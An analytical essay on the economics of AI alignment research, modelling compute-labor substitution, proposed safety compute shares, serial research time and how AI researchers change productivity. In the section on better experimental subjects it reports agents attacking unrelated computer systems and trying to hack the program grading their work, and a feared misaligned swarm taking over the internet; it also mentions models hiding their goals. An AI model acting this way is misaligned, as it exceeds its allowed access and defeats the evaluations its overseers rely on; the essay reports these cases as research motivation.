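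Which version is more realistic depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Some research, such as the study of behavior that appears only in the most capable models, requires models near the frontier. If those models grow as fast as the lab's total compute, a constant share of compute supports a constant number of experiments, and the share rule is about right. If researchers can learn as much from models of a fixed size, a case that theory-driven tests on small models fit more closely, the number of experiments grows with compute.

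### Whether researchers can replace compute

The best available estimate of how compute and labor combine depends on the same question about the size of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could improve AI software explosively without more chips. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, which Whitfill and Wu estimated from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

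Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and labor for the research it wants to do. With a CES function, the mix then follows

ln(K/L) = constant + e · ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and e is the elasticity. If the wage rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the company uses e percent more compute per employee.

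Using raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. An elasticity above 1 would make the two substitutes. In a second specification, they replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train those models. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labor perfect complements.

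Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose, as buyers do with a good substitute for labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a rising share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if their researchers could not do without them.

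There are reasons to doubt both estimates. The data consist of 27 annual observations, some wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second specification most, because it makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant across companies and years. The estimate of 2.58 also drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently.

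They don't say which specification is right. The first has better data, but accounting for the size of frontier models changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if the first were correct.

### More researchers with the same chips

With a fixed amount of compute, hiring runs into the CES function's ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1 (a negative θ). With equal weights on the two inputs, and before any loss from crowding, research effort grows as follows:

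| Elasticity | Staff doubled | Staff times 10 | Staff times 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 | none |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.89 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 16 | 325 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For an ordinary hiring program, it hardly matters whether the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is above or below 1. Doubling the staff gives nearly the same result at 0.89 as at 2.58. An elasticity of 0.89 does limit what added labor can achieve with fixed compute, but that limit is too high for any human workforce to reach. An elasticity close to zero would matter a great deal, because new researchers would then achieve almost nothing without new chips. Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 becomes important when labor grows by factors of hundreds or thousands, which could happen if AI systems did the research.

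The elasticity also provides a check on Gan's multiplier of 2.74. With the same staff and twenty times the compute, the equal-weight CES function gives 8.2 times the research effort at an elasticity of 2.58, and 1.9 times at an elasticity of 0.5. Gan's figure is between the two, closer to the lower one. If experiments and staff are close to perfect complements, 2.74 is too high, because the existing researchers could not use the extra chips.

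### What differs for alignment

Alignment includes more work that needs no compute than the AI research that Whitfill and Wu studied, which is one of several differences that affect the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Suppose half of alignment progress comes from theory and half from experiments in which labor and compute are perfect complements. With compute fixed and no crowding, a tenfold increase in staff would make theoretical progress ten times as fast and leave experimental progress unchanged, so total progress would be 5.5 times as fast. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of progress add up. If theoretical ideas are of little use until someone has tested them on large models, the shortage of compute would slow theoretical progress as well.

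Many alignment experiments also start from a model that a lab has already trained. Testing that model, examining its internal workings or briefly retraining it takes far less compute than training it from scratch. Capability researchers, by contrast, often have to train new models to test an idea. Each alignment researcher should therefore need less compute, if the lab grants access to the model.

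Alignment research may learn less from small experiments than capability research does. Whitfill and Wu's second specification accounts for researchers' ability to extrapolate from small experiments to larger models. If a result from an experiment at one thousandth of frontier scale carries over, a lab can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Capability researchers can often check such a prediction soon afterward by training the larger model and measuring its performance. Some alignment failures, such as a model hiding its goals, may not occur in small models at all, and a larger model that appears safe may only be better at hiding its goals.

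Whitfill and Wu's method would be hard to apply to alignment because they infer the elasticity from companies that choose freely between compute and labor at market prices. A safety team inside a lab usually gets its compute from managers who also want the chips for products and for training the next model. Academic groups often cannot afford large experiments, however they divide their budgets between compute and labor. In both settings, compute per researcher reflects budgets and company priorities more than the needs of the research. If safety teams have had too little compute and the elasticity is low, extra chips would speed up alignment research much more than extra people would, and much more than Gan's multiplier implies.

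### Proposed safety shares

Labs appear to give safety a small part of their compute. Gan cites an Anthropic estimate, based on approximate labels for what each job was doing, that safety took about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. Gan also reports an estimate that research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. At that proportion, safety's share of all compute would be less than 4 percent.

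Proposals go much further. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research and at least 70 percent to serve customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their proposal applies to money rather than compute specifically, and it covers more than alignment.

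OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. As worded, the pledge covered a fixed amount rather than a share of future compute. If a company's compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of the initial stock is 5 percent of the total after one year and less than 0.1 percent after four. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never supplied the promised amount.

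Under Gan's multiplier, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would make learning 1.62 times as fast. The multiplier would be 3.6 with ψ = 0 and α = 0.8, but only 1.04 with ψ = 0.9 and α = 0.2. Nobody has collected the evidence about ψ and α that a regulator would need to predict the effect of a 25 percent minimum.

Enforcement is also a problem, because most research is likely to mix safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used the compute for capability research would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Publication could also help safety researchers at different companies avoid duplicating work. But companies might keep their most advanced code out of research they have to publish, and they would then learn less from it about their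 most advanced systems. The proposal therefore starts with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raises it once the arrangement seems to work. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organizations.

Even honest safety research may speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. Its plan limits capability research to 5 percent of compute, so this spillover would double the effective share to 10 percent. If the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes, capabilities would advance 41 percent faster than the 5 percent limit alone would suggest.

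## Work that must be done in sequence

The standard equation treats time as one more source of effort. As long as λ is above zero, a large enough staff can finish any amount of research by any date, though a low λ may make that staff impossibly large. Real projects also need serial time, the calendar time that passes because some steps can't begin until earlier ones have finished. Serial time sets a minimum duration that hiring can't reduce. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this property serial depth and gives the example of a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one story before starting the next.

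A low λ and a serial chain have similar effects in a small field but very different effects in a large one. The table shows how long a project that takes ten years with its present staff would take with different numbers of staff. In the crowded project, λ is 0.5 and the steps can happen in any order. In the partly serial project, three of the ten years are serial, and the rest of the work divides perfectly among any number of people. The last column combines three serial years with a λ of 0.5 for the rest of the work.

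| Staff compared with today | Crowded | Partly serial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The partly serial project follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. The computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued for making single processors faster instead of building machines with many of them. The steps that a program has to run in order would limit what the extra processors could achieve. In its usual form, the law is

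speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

where s is the serial share of the original running time and N is the number of processors, or here the size of the staff compared with today. As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/s. If 30 percent of the work is serial, no amount of parallel labor can make the whole project go more than 3.3 times as fast.

A floor of this kind is hard to detect from a field's early growth. Until the staff has grown more than fivefold, the partly serial project gains more from hiring than the crowded one does. An economist who estimated λ from the partly serial project's first few hires would get 0.7, but λ falls to 0.19 at ten times the original staff and 0.02 at a hundred times.

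Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of work is fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), which models how people work with AI agents, contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which fixes the time and lets the work grow. If serial steps take up 30 percent of a ten-year program, ten times the staff could do 7.3 times as much work in the same ten years (0.3 + 0.7 × 10). Extra people therefore help much more if safety comes from many partial results than if it depends on finishing one long chain of steps.

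### Soares's case for protecting serial time

In 2022, Soares used serial time to argue against the common claim that research speeding up both alignment and AI in general is worthwhile as long as it advances alignment more than capabilities. The dispute concerns differential technological development, the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

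Soares illustrates the objection with a deliberately simple example, in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can work on these four at the same time, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. A project that completed all 900 person-years of divisible work but brought AGI two years closer would leave the field one year too few to finish the four long pieces.

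The long pieces make up only a tenth of the labor, but they determine the finishing date. Computer scientists similarly distinguish a computation's work, which is its total number of operations, from its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that must be done one after another. In Soares's example, the work is 1,000 years and the depth is 25 years. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies this distinction to machine learning and argues that models built to compute in parallel must fail at inherently serial problems.

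The example also shows why the ratio of alignment progress to capability progress can mislead. Suppose a line of research saves four years of divisible work and brings AGI two years closer, a ratio of two to one. The field gains two years of margin if the divisible work would finish last even after the savings, but loses two years if the longest chain would have finished last.

Soares bases the long stages on the history of mathematics and physics. Technical fields often develop around concepts that are subtly wrong. A new generation then masters those concepts and the tools built on them while still young enough to look for a different approach. Some advances also needed one person to spend years rethinking the basic ideas, as with Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years would not be enough,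 however many people joined the field. Soares describes even 25 years as optimistic for this kind of change.

Some kinds of alignment work are more serial than others. Many people can study how existing models behave at the same time, and with good tools a very large group might learn how one artificial mind thinks. Work that needs a new theory of minds or goals is more serial. Soares is therefore more favorable to theoretical research that might advance capabilities, because it also makes progress on the steps that can't be rushed. The researchers who do it also seem less likely to publish results that others could use to build stronger AI.

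### Objections

The most common reply is that the best alignment research needs advanced models to study, so part of the sequence may have to wait for them. In image recognition, for example, researchers could make sense of most features in deep networks trained on photographs, but not of those in small networks trained on handwritten digits. The serial time available for work that depends on a future model is the time between that model's appearance and the arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose the model is six years away and dangerous AI is ten. Bringing both forward by two years still leaves four years between them, while delaying only dangerous AI by two years leaves six.

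Soares expects that interval to be short because several groups are likely to reach the same point at about the same time, important results tend to leak or be published, and excited developers may persuade themselves that it is safe to go on. By then, more researchers would want to work on alignment and funding would be easier to find, but those changes would add labor without adding time. Others who share this view point out that researchers will be able to study advanced models whenever those models arrive, so hastening their arrival loses years of earlier work without adding any later ones.

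Nobody knows how many stages there are or how long they last. Ord thinks serial depth is a reason to start some research early, but is less certain of it than of any other effect of timing. Examples from business suggest that a lead of a couple of years is enough. Ord also weighs this reason against nearsightedness, the difficulty of judging which work will matter to a distant problem. Nearsightedness could plausibly give specific research done now less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. One reader sympathetic to Soares estimated that a demanding new field needs 30 to 40 years to mature, which would leave alignment decades short. These estimates of the time needed differ by more than a factor of ten, and none comes from measuring alignment research.

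Other critics think the historical examples are too favorable to Soares, because they come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial human activities. Engineering work is easier to divide, and technology has advanced quickly in wartime, when governments put many people to work on it. Soares's defenders answer that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, and that many engineers could help apply and improve a sound framework only after researchers have found one.

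Stages may also overlap. Ten two-year stages take 20 years if each has to finish before the next begins, but only 11 if each can start when the one before it is half done. Extra people can help stages overlap by starting on a later stage before anyone knows the result of the earlier one. If the earlier stage has four equally likely results and separate teams prepare for two of them, there is an even chance that one team has prepared for the right result. The labor of at least one team would be wasted, but the field could save calendar time. The minimum serial time is therefore hardest to reduce where nobody can yet guess what the next stage will be about, which is how Soares describes the search for new concepts.

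Finally, safety may not depend on finishing the serial work. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that although a definitive solution could easily take many years, which AI developers can't count on having, they could still reach a good outcome without deep understanding. It proposes a plan called Bumpers for doing so. If that is right, Soares's serial work would be valuable but not essential, and extra years would matter mainly for the more divisible research on existing systems.

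### A model with ten stages

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) gives a numerical model of work that must be done in sequence. In its main example, the plan is to find a way of making people more intelligent and then have them work on alignment. For the first 20 years after the method exists, they have no chance of solving the problem. They then have to complete ten stages of inquiry in order, each taking two years on average. Each year, there is also a 5 percent chance that AGI brings ruin. To simplify the calculation, the paper assumes that progress on the plan doesn't affect when ruin comes and that without the plan ruin is eventually certain.

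The time for the ten stages follows an Erlang distribution, which describes the total of several independent waits with the same average. Each wait is exponential, so a stage is as likely to end in the next month if it has already lasted five years as if it has just begun. An Erlang distribution has two parameters. Its shape is the number of stages, here 10, and its rate is the number of stages completed per year, here ½. The probability density of finishing after t years is

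f(t) = (1/2)^10 · t^9 · e^(−t/2) / 9!

Completing all ten stages takes 20 years on average, with a standard deviation of 6.3 years. The chance of finishing is 3 percent within 10 years, 54 percent within 20 and 93 percent within 30. A single exponential stage that also averaged 20 years would have a 39 percent chance of ending within 10. A long chain almost rules out an early finish because it would require good luck at nearly every stage.

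The plan can work only if the world avoids ruin during the wait and during each stage that follows. If work begins in 5 years, the first useful research starts in year 25, and the chance of avoiding ruin until then is 0.95^25, or 27.7 percent. A 5 percent yearly chance of ruin equals a hazard of 0.051, so a stage that ends at a rate of 0.5 per year finishes before ruin with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.051), or about 0.907. The chance of completing ten such stages is 37.7 percent, which makes the overall chance of success 10.4 percent. If work begins in 10 years, the overall chance is 8.1 percent.

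Starting in 5 years instead of 10 therefore cuts the probability of ruin by about 2.3 percentage points. Starting in 5 instead of 15 cuts it by 4.2 points, and starting in 10 instead of 15 by 1.8. Multiplying the years saved by the yearly probability of ruin around the time the plan would finish is simpler and gives similar results. That yearly probability is about half a percentage point if the plan starts in 5 to 10 years, so starting five years earlier cuts the probability of ruin by roughly 2.5 points.

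Starting a plan n years earlier has the same effect on its chance of success as moving the whole distribution of ruin dates n years later. If the plan starts at date s and takes time D, and ruin comes at date A, the plan succeeds when D < A − s. Subtracting five years from s therefore gives the same probability as adding five to A. Adding five to A means there is no chance of ruin for five years, after which the yearly chance of 5 percent begins. For a plan due to start in 10 years, either change raises the chance of success from 8.1 to 10.4 percent.

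The equivalence doesn't hold if the delay also affects the plan. For instance, a pause that kept researchers from studying stronger models could move s later along with A and leave the gap unchanged. The equivalence also doesn't cover policies that make AI less dangerous each year without postponing the danger. The next table shows how the model's results change with the yearly chance of ruin if the plan starts today.

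| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance that the plan finishes first | Loss from starting a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 67 percent | 0.67 points |
| 3 percent | 30 percent | 0.90 points |
| 5 percent | 13.5 percent | 0.68 points |
| 10 percent | 1.8 percent | 0.18 points |

An extra year is worth most when the yearly chance of ruin is moderate. At 10 percent, ruin will probably come long before the plan finishes, with or without that year, and at 1 percent the plan will probably finish first either way. *The benefit of intervening sooner* also considers a yearly chance of 3 percent, at which starting in 10 years instead of 15 saves 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 at 5 percent.

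The number of two-year stages matters at least as much. Starting in 5 years instead of 10 would be worth 3.9 points with five stages and 0.9 with twenty. Dividing the same 20 years differently has a smaller effect, with one long stage giving 3.1 points and ten short ones giving 2.3. For this model, a rough estimate of the total serial time is therefore more useful than an exact count of the stages.

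The 20-year wait is the only fixed minimum in the model. The ten stages must happen in order, but any of them could end quickly. How much more people would help depends on whether they share results. If ten groups each work through all ten stages independently, the median time until one group finishes falls from 19.3 years to 11.5. If they share every result, all of them move on as soon as one completes a stage, and the work goes ten times as fast. Having to work in order therefore limits the gains from hiring only if the stages have minimum durations of their own.

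The model also assumes that research provides no safety until all ten stages are complete. In Gan's calibration, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also uses, even the first month of research lowers the hazard. If each of the ten stages added some protection when it ended, average protection would also grow steadily, by half a stage's worth a year. An extra year early in the program would then have an immediate benefit.

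The ten-stage model's results need scaling down for the chance that the researchers never solve alignment and for the chance that ruin would not have happened even without their work. *The benefit of intervening sooner* also acknowledges that speeding up such a plan by 5 or 10 years may be unrealistic.

### What makes the steps slow

Steps can be slow because people need time to understand something, experiments take time to run, or institutions take time to act. AI workers could shorten some of these delays much more than others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that AI writes code so quickly at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint on software development, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

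Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Amdahl's law predicts a gain well below eightfold, because coding is only part of research. If coding had taken 60 percent of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go 2.1 times as fast.

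Running more copies of an AI system, like hiring more people, doesn't reduce the minimum time needed for work that must be done in sequence, but running a faster system can. AI systems are usually much faster than humans at the tasks they can solve, as Kwa notes elsewhere, so they could shorten steps that consist of thinking. Suppose a two-year stage takes 14 months of thinking, 6 months of experiments and 4 months of persuading a lab to use the result. If AI did all the thinking 30 times as fast, the stage would take 10.5 months, and ten such stages would take 8.7 years instead of 20. If people still had to do half of the thinking at their own speed, the ten stages would take 14.4 years.

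#### Human understanding

The most disputed part is how much thinking people must do themselves. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning the AI agent can't predict what its human user wants. People have to specify those decisions, check the results and correct mistakes. This fraction corresponds to the serial share in Amdahl's law.

Liang simulated tasks of up to 5,000 decisions, 30 percent of them novel. More accurate agents that caught most of their own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but doubling the task's size still doubled the human effort. As Liang acknowledges, that result follows largely from the model's assumptions that the fraction of novel decisions is fixed and that each one takes a constant amount of effort. Agents that learned during a task could need far less help as they went on.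 Automatic checks, such as tests for code or formal proofs in mathematics, would also reduce verification work.

Soares considers alignment theory the most serial work, but it needs few experiments, so fast AI thinkers might speed it up the most. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will accelerate first because their results take less time to check. That applies well to a theorem with a precise statement, but a person may still need to understand a new concept of "goal" or "deception" to check whether it captures the danger that matters.

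*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two ways human understanding could matter. In the additive model, people and AI systems each complete some of a fixed amount of research, and since AI will do most of it, research by people today counts for little. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems, and get more useful work from them when they understand the problem better. Learning that takes people years would then be worth starting before capable AI workers exist. In a reply to the post, one reader predicts that this need for expert supervisors won't last long, and that the inability to deploy stronger AI safely will hold back research more. The reader still recommends starting early on problems that AI will find hard to speed up, including very conceptual work and policy.

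The order in which AI speeds up different fields also affects the serial time available for alignment. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) forecasts that most capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. In that case, advanced AI would arrive sooner while the slow stages of alignment research still ran at human speed.

#### Experiments

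Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment run faster, and the clearest examples come from biology. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) points out that automation can speed up sample handling and data collection but can't shorten many of the biological processes under study, such as protein folding and enzyme reactions. Liang notes that a drug trial would still last years even if AI could design the perfect drug in seconds.

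Alignment experiments are usually much quicker than clinical trials, but parts of them must also be done in sequence. Training updates a model many times, and each update starts from the result of the previous one. Adding chips speeds up each update only to a point. A study of how a model's goals change over months of use also takes months, unless researchers can simulate that use convincingly.

AI workers could still reduce the number of experiments that must run in sequence. They could choose more informative experiments, find smaller models that give the same answer, or run several alternatives at once and continue from the best. If a project needs six two-month rounds and better planning eliminates three, it finishes six months sooner, although each remaining round takes as long as before. The saving also depends on compute, since running alternatives at the same time takes more chips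 than running them one after another.

#### Institutions

An alignment result doesn't protect anyone until AI developers use it. A lab may first have to change its training methods, test the new version and convince its managers that the cost is justified. Regulators need time to consult and write rules. Researchers can take years to accept new ideas, especially counterintuitive ones, and training the next group of researchers also takes years.

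AI workers can draft standards, write software and explain results quickly, but they can't make a government vote sooner or make people trust a method before they have seen it work. Some of the time adoption takes can overlap with the research. A regulator can set up inspections before researchers agree on what inspectors should look for, and a lab can reserve time for safety tests that don't exist yet. But if adoption takes two years and none of it overlaps, alignment research has to finish two years before the arrival date to be of any use.

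## More capable models as subjects and as researchers

A month of alignment research may achieve more when better AI models exist. Gan expresses this as a safety yield σ(F) that depends on the capability of the best models, F, so that protection grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s),

where y(s) is the learning multiplier for compute. F runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan's baseline keeps the yield constant. A variant, motivated by a model of Bostrom's in which a later pause can be worth more, sets

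σ(F) = σ(0) · e^(gF),

with g = ln 3, so the yield triples between F = 0 and F = 1. Gan chose the tripling as an illustration.

Most of the increase would come late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its range and 3 months to cover the second.

| Month | Capability F | Yield compared with the start | Later hazard removed by a month of research |
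|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 8 percent |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 9 percent |
| 12 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 11 percent |
| 15 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 14 percent |
| 18 | 1 | 3.0 | 23 percent |

A rising yield speeds up research much as a positive φ does, and the two are hard to distinguish while AI and alignment knowledge advance together. A pause in capability progress would distinguish them, because alignment research would keep accelerating if it were building on its own results, whereas the yield would stay at its current level if the acceleration came from improving models. Gan treats the effect of safety work on AI progress as fixed, so F doesn't depend on S.

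More capable models should raise the yield of alignment research in two ways. They make better experimental subjects because they resemble the systems that researchers will eventually have to align, and they can do some of the research.

### Better subjects

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a slowdown makes sense now but made little sense in 2023, because current models are much better subjects for alignment research. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks, so he compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In his view, one or two extra years before models reach critical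 levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

Amodei also describes a failure that the models of 2023 could hardly have produced. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Researchers can now study how such behavior arises instead of only speculating about it.

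The essay gives no figure for how much more productive alignment research has become, and Amodei, who wrote it, runs a company that builds frontier models. The bacteria comparison also leaves open when models become good enough to study. By 2029, researchers may think the 2026 models were poor stand-ins for the ones they face then. If the yield from research keeps rising as models improve, researchers will always have a reason to wait for better models before spending time on it, and only the growing danger of building and running those models gives them a reason to stop waiting. Amodei does base the case for acting now on that danger, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

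Ord reached a similar conclusion about timing in 2014, but his reason was nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will matter. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may learn afterward that another danger mattered more, that a different part of the problem was critical, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easy. Several moderate doubts can cut the value of early research to Ord's "less than a tenth". Suppose a project has a 50 percent chance of addressing the right danger, a 50 percent chance of taking an approach that still applies when it matters, and a 40 percent chance of finding something nobody else would have found in time. If the three are independent, the project has a 10 percent chance of being useful.

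Ord and Amodei give different reasons why early researchers are at a disadvantage, and these have different implications for theory. Ord says early researchers lack information about what the problem will look like, which affects theorists as much as experimenters. Amodei says they lack something to experiment on, which matters little to someone proving theorems about rational agents. If Amodei's reason is the main one, experimental work becomes much more productive as models become more capable, while the productivity of theory stays roughly the same. Soares's advice to start the slow conceptual work early is compatible with Amodei's reason but harder to reconcile with Ord's.

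In 2014, Ord thought most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, and recommended spending about a decade building up the field and choosing its direction before doing more research on specific risks. That decade has passed and forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner, so Ord's argument for postponing research on specific risks is now much weaker.

### Early results that fade and early results that last

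Old results lose value if AI developers change their methods or if stronger models behave differently. Gan represents this with an additional term:

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − d · (dF/dt) · S.

The parameter d measures how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises. At d = ln 2, half of what researchers knew at F = 0 still protects the model at F = 1. If the yield also triples over the same range, a month of research at the end gives the final model six times as much protection as a month at the start.

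Many people think of depreciation as a yearly loss instead, as accountants do for machinery. The difference has large consequences for the value of a delay. Take a field that produces one unit of knowledge every year and loses a fixed share of its existing stock every year:

| Yearly loss | Value left from work done 5 years before arrival | Value left from work done 10 years before arrival | Stock after 10 years of work | Added by an 11th year |
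|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 100 percent | 10 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 6.5 | 0.35 |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| 30 percent | 17 percent | 3 percent | 3.2 | 0.03 |

At a yearly loss of 20 percent, work done ten years before arrival is worth about a ninth as much as work done at the end. Delaying arrival by a year adds very little, because the researchers produce one new unit while the existing stock of 4.5 loses 0.9. If knowledge fades only when capability advances, as in Gan's equation, nothing is lost in a year when capability doesn't advance. Such a year just before arrival would add the full unit, about nine times as much as under the constant yearly loss.

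Gan's version seems more accurate for a pause, because alignment results go out of date mainly when the systems they describe do. It is less clear that this holds for a slowdown that limits chips but lets developers change their methods. They might switch designs every year without getting much nearer to dangerous capability, and each switch could make old alignment results useless.

If Ord's "less than a tenth" applies to work done at the beginning of the 25 to 35 years that Ord expected, it implies a fairly modest loss, because work that loses 6 to 9 percent of its value a year would lose nine tenths of it by the end. Work in a field that moves as fast as AI could easily lose value faster.

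Some early work avoids this decay by changing what later researchers do. Ord distinguishes direct research from three other uses of labor that are better done early: correcting a field's course, improving its members' skills, and increasing the labor available later. Ord finds it quite plausible that such work could be worth ten times as much if done early.

For example, suppose a field does 1 unit of work in its first year, its yearly output then grows by 20 percent a year for the ten years until arrival, and its results lose 20 percent of their value each year. If researchers spend the first year on direct research, 0.11 units of that work survive at arrival. If they spend it finding a better direction that makes all later work 5 percent more productive, the field has an extra 0.91 units at arrival, more than eight times as much. This result depends on the assumed 5 percent, and choosing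 a wrong direction would do harm on the same scale.

The two kinds of work overlap. Ord points out that a field may need some early direct research to learn whether a danger is real, or to win the academic credibility that attracts more researchers. That research could remain valuable for the direction it set even after its results became obsolete. In the standard equation, this benefit would appear as a higher φ, which may be positive even in a field whose individual findings lose their value quickly.

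### How AI labor changes the inputs

AI systems that do alignment research affect the production function in at least three ways. They add labor, shorten the steps that consist of thinking, and change how much a lab can do with its chips.

Adding copies of an AI system is far easier than hiring researchers, but the copies may duplicate one another's work more than people do. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and tend to have the same ideas, whereas human researchers differ in their training and hunches. λ could therefore be lower for AI labor than for human labor unless someone makes the copies work on different things.

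A low λ matters less when labor is abundant. With λ = 0.5, a thousand agents work about 32 times as fast as one, so two months of continuous work takes them about two days. At λ = 1, it would take them less than an hour and a half. But experiments could make the project take longer than that. If it requires twenty two-hour training runs, each depending on the result of the last, it takes at least 40 hours however many agents work on it.

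AI agents that do research run on chips, so compute becomes a source of labor. Suppose research effort is the Cobb-Douglas combination of labor and experiments, with equal exponents of 0.5. With a fixed human staff, doubling the compute raises effort by 41 percent. If AI agents do the work and a lab always gives them half of its chips, doubling the compute doubles the agents, the experiments and therefore effort. If crowding among the agents is included, with λ = 0.5, the same doubling raises effort by 68 percent. Gan's learning multiplier, which gives the compute-using half of learning an exponent of 0.5, may therefore understate what extra compute could do once AI can replace researchers.

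Agents also compete with experiments for chips. A lab that gives safety a small share of its compute may have to choose between running more agents and running experiments for the ones it already has. Choosing better experiments eases this conflict, and researchers have begun to measure it.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research and development. The model acts only as the researcher, and the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so differences in coding ability don't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 AI chip or 120 hours of calendar time.

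Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. The score is a compute multiplier. A researcher who matches the expert's result with half the experimental compute, counting experiments that run one after another, has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

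If the multiplier applied to alignment, it would act like extra compute in Gan's rule. Multiplying effective compute by 2.3 makes learning 26 percent faster (confidence interval 4 to 55 percent). Another year of doubling every three months would raise the speed to 3.5 times the level with human experts, compared with 1.5 times for a year at the older pace.

The multiplier could also shorten experiments that must happen in sequence. In the earlier example, faster thinking cut a two-year stage to 10.5 months. If better choices also cut the 6 months of experiments by a factor of 2.3, the stage takes 7.1 months, and more than half of that time is spent persuading the lab to use the result.

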